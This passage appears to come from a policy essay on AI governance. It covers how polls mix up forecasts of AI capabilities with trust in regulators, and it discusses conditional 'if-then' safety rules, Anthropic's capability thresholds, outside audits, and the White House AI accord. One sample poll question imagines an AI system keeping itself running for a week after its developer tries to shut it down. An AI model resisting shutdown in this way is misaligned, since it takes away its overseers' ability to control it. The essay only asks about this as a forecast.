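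Forecasters can check their beliefs against nearer events. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers forecasts of a randomised trial that tested how much access to language models helps people do laboratory work. Superforecasters predicted the result better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After participants saw the result and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak fell within a notably narrower range. Because they saw both together, it is unclear how much of the narrowing was due to the trial result.

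### When the regulator really does affect the technology

A forecaster may also be right to give a different c for a different regulator, because a body that can halt large training runs or control who buys advanced chips affects what companies can build. At a workshop run by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, participants considered whether more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. Aldred reports that their median forecast was 51% or 68%, depending on government policy towards AI hardware.

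An interviewer can tell such a judgement from a mistake by asking the forecaster how the regulator would delay the capability, then changing only that and asking for c again. Suppose she lowered c to 30% because the new department could refuse permission for large training runs. If the department loses that power but keeps its name, staff and minister, her c should go back up. If c stays at 30%, she was reacting to the department itself.

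## How policymakers can separate the two, or decide without agreement

Governments have to rely on polls and written consultations to learn what the public thinks, and many of these ask about the technology, the rule and the regulator at once. In September 2026, for example, Quinnipiac University found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development".

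One person may have said yes because she expects AI to become dangerous, another because he would support any rule restraining companies he dislikes, and a third because the word "independent" made her think of scientists she trusts. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Pollsters could better tell these three reasons apart by asking about each one separately.

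| Subject | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| What AI will do | How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that by the end of 2030 an AI system will be able to keep itself running for a week after its developer tries to shut it down? |
| The rule | Suppose an AI system could do this. Should the law forbid its release until it passes a safety test, even if that delays useful products by a year? |
| The regulator | Who should decide whether it passes: a new federal agency, the AI companies, an international body, experts who work for neither the government nor the companies, nobody on this list, or don't know? |

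The second question asks people to suppose that the capability exists, so those who doubt it can still say what they would want if they were wrong. The third offers "nobody on this list" and "don't know" as separate answers, because distrusting every candidate is different from having no opinion. If someone wants the rule but trusts nobody to apply it, no forecast will resolve their objection.

In a consultation, where people can write as much as they like, officials could also ask each objector what would change her mind: a different test result, regulator or rule. They could then count the objections by what would resolve them, instead of just counting people for and against.

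*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) came close to separating the questions. It surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025, and 78% rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI systems at six or more out of ten. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". The paper treats this as having no opinion, but some of these people may have distrusted all the options. Operating an AI system is also different from policing it, and someone might want a company to operate it and the government to police it.

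Among otherwise similar people, each extra point in the importance rating went with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", about 12% higher odds of choosing the US government, and about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms.

### Who should judge whether a model is safe

Independent experts usually rank first when pollsters include them as an option. They led the Navigator Research poll described earlier, in which 17% trusted nobody on the list. Gallup found that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to run safety tests, while similar shares wanted the government (54%) and the companies together (53%) to write the rules.

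The ranking below the experts is less stable. Fathom (2025) found that 50% trusted technology companies to govern AI, while only 35% trusted the federal government. In Navigator's later poll, a new federal agency ranked above the companies. The companies' reputation may have suffered between the two polls, but a new agency also has no past record to count against it.

Poll results change when experts are not among the choices. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June poll that asked people whether the government or Anthropic was the better judge of whether a model was safe. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, while 56% said they did not know enough about the situation. Similarly, Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters polled in battleground areas overwhelmingly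 favoured a new federal AI agency. A politician who read only the second poll could easily miss that many people would prefer someone other than a federal agency to do the job.

"Independent experts" may be popular partly because each respondent can imagine experts she likes. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that those who stay in universities rely on companies for computing power. Pollsters would learn more by naming an organisation and telling respondents who pays it and who appoints its staff.

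People may also want one body to test a model and another to decide what to do about the result. In Verasight's poll, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one. If the government and a company disagreed about safety, 49% wanted the government to have the final say and 16% wanted the company to have it.

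### Rules that wait for evidence

Policymakers can sometimes act without settling the technical question by adopting a *conditional rule*, which takes effect only if a stated event occurs, such as a model passing a test for a dangerous ability. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the redrafting of Anthropic's safety policy, argued for such rules in 2024, calling them "if-then commitments". People who disagree about future AI abilities can accept the same rule, because someone who thinks the ability will never arrive expects the rule never to apply.

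The earlier formula shows why this works. An ordinary rule costs K whether or not the capability arrives, but a conditional rule costs K only if it does, so its expected cost is c × K. The test for supporting it becomes

c × (h0 − h1) × L > c × K

and c cancels out. Person C trusted the regulator but gave the capability only a 10% chance, and so opposed a rule that would prevent an expected loss of 0.6 at a cost of 2. If the rule is conditional, its expected cost falls to 0.2 and C supports it. Person B, who thinks the regulator is nearly useless, still opposes it. Even if the capability arrived, she would expect the rule to prevent a loss of only 1 at a cost of 2.

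This leaves out the cost of testing and assumes that somebody can tell when the capability has arrived. C would reject the conditional rule if there were more than about a 22% chance that the judges would announce a capability that does not exist. Person A, who thinks the capability is as likely as not, has more reason to worry that the judges will miss a real one. If A thinks the chance of a miss is above 50%, the ordinary rule is the better choice. A and C therefore still have to agree on who will judge, even though they no longer have to agree about AI.

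### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic applied conditional rules to itself. In September 2023 it promised to adopt stricter safeguards if its models reached certain capability levels, such as being able to help make biological weapons, and to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place first. On 24 February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause.

Anthropic (2026) explains that capability levels set in advance proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards anyway as a precaution. However, because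 it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, discusses two other reasons for the change. Anthropic thought that if it paused alone, less responsible companies could take the lead. The old policy also gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, partly because a clause let it lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

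The weakness was that Anthropic decided whether the condition was met, would face the consequences if it was, and could change the condition. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between February and the end of May 2026. The new policy requires regular public risk reports but requires outside review of them only in narrow circumstances, so Williams and Freund say the company will be "grading its own homework".

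On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) explains that the threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. The policy applies if Anthropic observes or expects the doubling. The company said it had relied on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A document dated the day before said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold.

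A good argument for acting on expectations is that by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind those scores is already over. Measurements can also fall too close to a threshold to settle whether it has been crossed. METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, when the threshold was 2.

But a condition that depends on a forecast brings back the disagreement that conditional rules are meant to avoid. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. Its forecasts were among the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment, so someone who suspects the company of exaggerating its progress to impress investors cannot check them.

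Anthropic also no longer risks a pause by reaching the threshold. Instead, it commits to pursuing goals such as keeping central records of its important AI development work. These milder consequences may have made the company readier to declare that it had reached the threshold, which would fit Williams and Freund's point about incentives, but one announcement is not enough to confirm this.

A legislature could avoid some of these problems by naming an outside judge and deciding in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. In that case, the safeguards would apply if the developer has to show that its model is below the threshold, but not if the regulator has to show that the model is above it. People who distrust developers will prefer the first rule and people who distrust regulators the second, so the choice needs open debate.

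### Disclosure and outside audits

Disclosure and audits let people rely less on a company's word. They also appeal to people with very different forecasts, including the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps.

California's SB 53, one of the first laws of this kind, requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund add that it requires quarterly risk reports. Readers can compare what a company published with what it did, whatever they think of its motives. But the companies write their own frameworks, and it is hard to tell when a company has broken a vague promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions.

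The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check that they work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee them all.

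The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced some on 3 December, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for the controls, and it "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

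The people involved disagree about how much the Accord achieves. It creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), officials believe that audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of ordinary government oversight. That may be true when a company misleads its investors. But securities law is meant to protect investors, so it gives less protection to people harmed by a model if the harm doesn't lower the share price.

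### Who audits the auditors

Someone who distrusts a company has little reason to trust an auditor the company selects and pays. METR avoids part of this problem because it runs on donations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But it still depends on companies for access, and Anthropic's redactions limited what it could publish.

A law could instead have the regulator assign auditors at random and pay them from a fee on all developers. It could also have a second auditor repeat some of the work. If two auditors each miss 30% of serious faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% will get past both. If both depend on the same company for information, they are likely to miss the same faults, and the figure could stay close to 30%.

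Government staff could do the testing themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, suggests that this could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading developers. However, the framework's requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI, the federal centre for testing AI, had the staff and tools to keep up with new models.

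Elon Musk proposes letting rival AI companies review each new model for a week or two before its release, with the government stepping in only if a company ignores a problem (Fortune, *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models*). Rivals have the skill to find faults and a motive to report them, but they also have a motive to exaggerate faults to delay a competitor, or to go easy on each other in the hope of similar treatment.

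Many people trust neither the companies nor the government. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October survey of 2,980 Americans on AI and data centres. On the development of data centres, 71% did not trust big technology companies and 59% did not trust the national government, so at least 30% trusted neither.

The Accord does little for these people. The company employs the internal team, hires the auditor and appoints the directors who read the report, and the government cannot compel any of it. SB 53 does more, because outsiders can read what the companies publish. These people would gain most from checks that don't depend on one body's honesty, such as publishing test methods so that others can repeat them, or using reviewers with opposing interests. Courts could also make companies pay for severe harm. The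 Institute for Security and Technology thinks such liability would attach consequences to the other obligations, but says the proposed framework leaves the details unsettled.

Companies' support for regulation may not reassure people either. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* says that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. But in Verasight's poll, 43% thought the industry's proposals for regulating itself were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

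### Expiry dates, limited powers and a choice of regulator

An expiry date can make a law more acceptable to people who doubt the regulator. B expects the unconditional rule to prevent a loss of 0.5 at a cost of 2, a net harm of 1.5. If the costs and benefits are spread evenly over ten years and the law expires after two, the net harm falls to 0.3. She would still vote against it, but she has much less reason to fight it, and a good record of inspections could persuade her to support renewal.

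Changing technology is another reason for a time limit. Scott Kupor, a leader of Trump's AI task force, told Curi that it would be a mistake to write rules as if knowledge were static. A law that expires unless Congress reviews it would meet part of his objection to rigid legislation. However, companies might wait for the law to lapse, or it might lapse because Congress cannot agree. Congress could reduce these risks by having the law continue unless an independent review finds that it has failed, but this would give less protection to someone who fears that officials will never give up a power.

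Limiting a regulator's powers involves a similar trade-off. It lowers K for people who fear abuse, but it raises h1 for people who fear the regulator will be too weak. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 grants a very limited power. Newsday (2026) reports that it lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees. Limits are unlikely to reassure people who can't see what they are, and the government kept the details confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them.

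The choice of regulator matters most to people like B, who accept the technical case. Trump has said he may set up a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the president chose all ten members, trust in the board would probably rise and fall with trust in the president, as trust in the government's regulation of AI did after the 2024 election. Long, staggered terms and members chosen by several bodies could weaken that link. Shared control might also explain why the partnerships in Sargent's survey were popular, but the survey did not ask people for their reasons.

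### The case against separating them

Wynne's argument about GM crops applies to the whole attempt to separate views about AI capabilities from trust in institutions. If people object to an institution, starting a survey with questions about what AI will be able to do makes the technology the main subject and their objection a source of error. Officials could use the results to respond to technical doubts with evidence and to distrust with a publicity campaign, without changing who makes the decisions.

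*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes a related point about protests against AI, arguing that people do not want corporations and investors alone to decide their future. It cites British figures showing that 89% wanted an independent AI regulator with real powers, and 84% feared that the government cared more about the technology industry than about public safety. Asking people who have already stated these concerns to estimate the probability of a dangerous capability could look like changing the subject.

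Mixing the two questions makes objections to the regulator easier to ignore. If officials record only that someone opposes a new AI system, they can assume she misunderstands the technology, as many officials assumed about opponents of GM food. If they record that she accepts the forecast but rejects the regulator, they can't answer her with another safety test. Separating the answers also protects people with technical objections, whom officials might otherwise dismiss as hostile to government.

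This reply works only if the answers about institutions can change the decision. A consultation should therefore ask early whether anyone should build the system and who should decide. The government should say beforehand which parts of its plan are still open. If it has already chosen the regulator and will not reconsider, asking whom people trust will probably make the distrust worse.

Who runs the consultation also matters. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that less than half of American adults trust information from government agencies. People who doubt the agency may also doubt its description of the technology, so their answers to the technical question would partly measure their trust in the agency. An agency could have critics and supporters of the rule write the description together, and ask respondents whether they believe the description before asking anything else.
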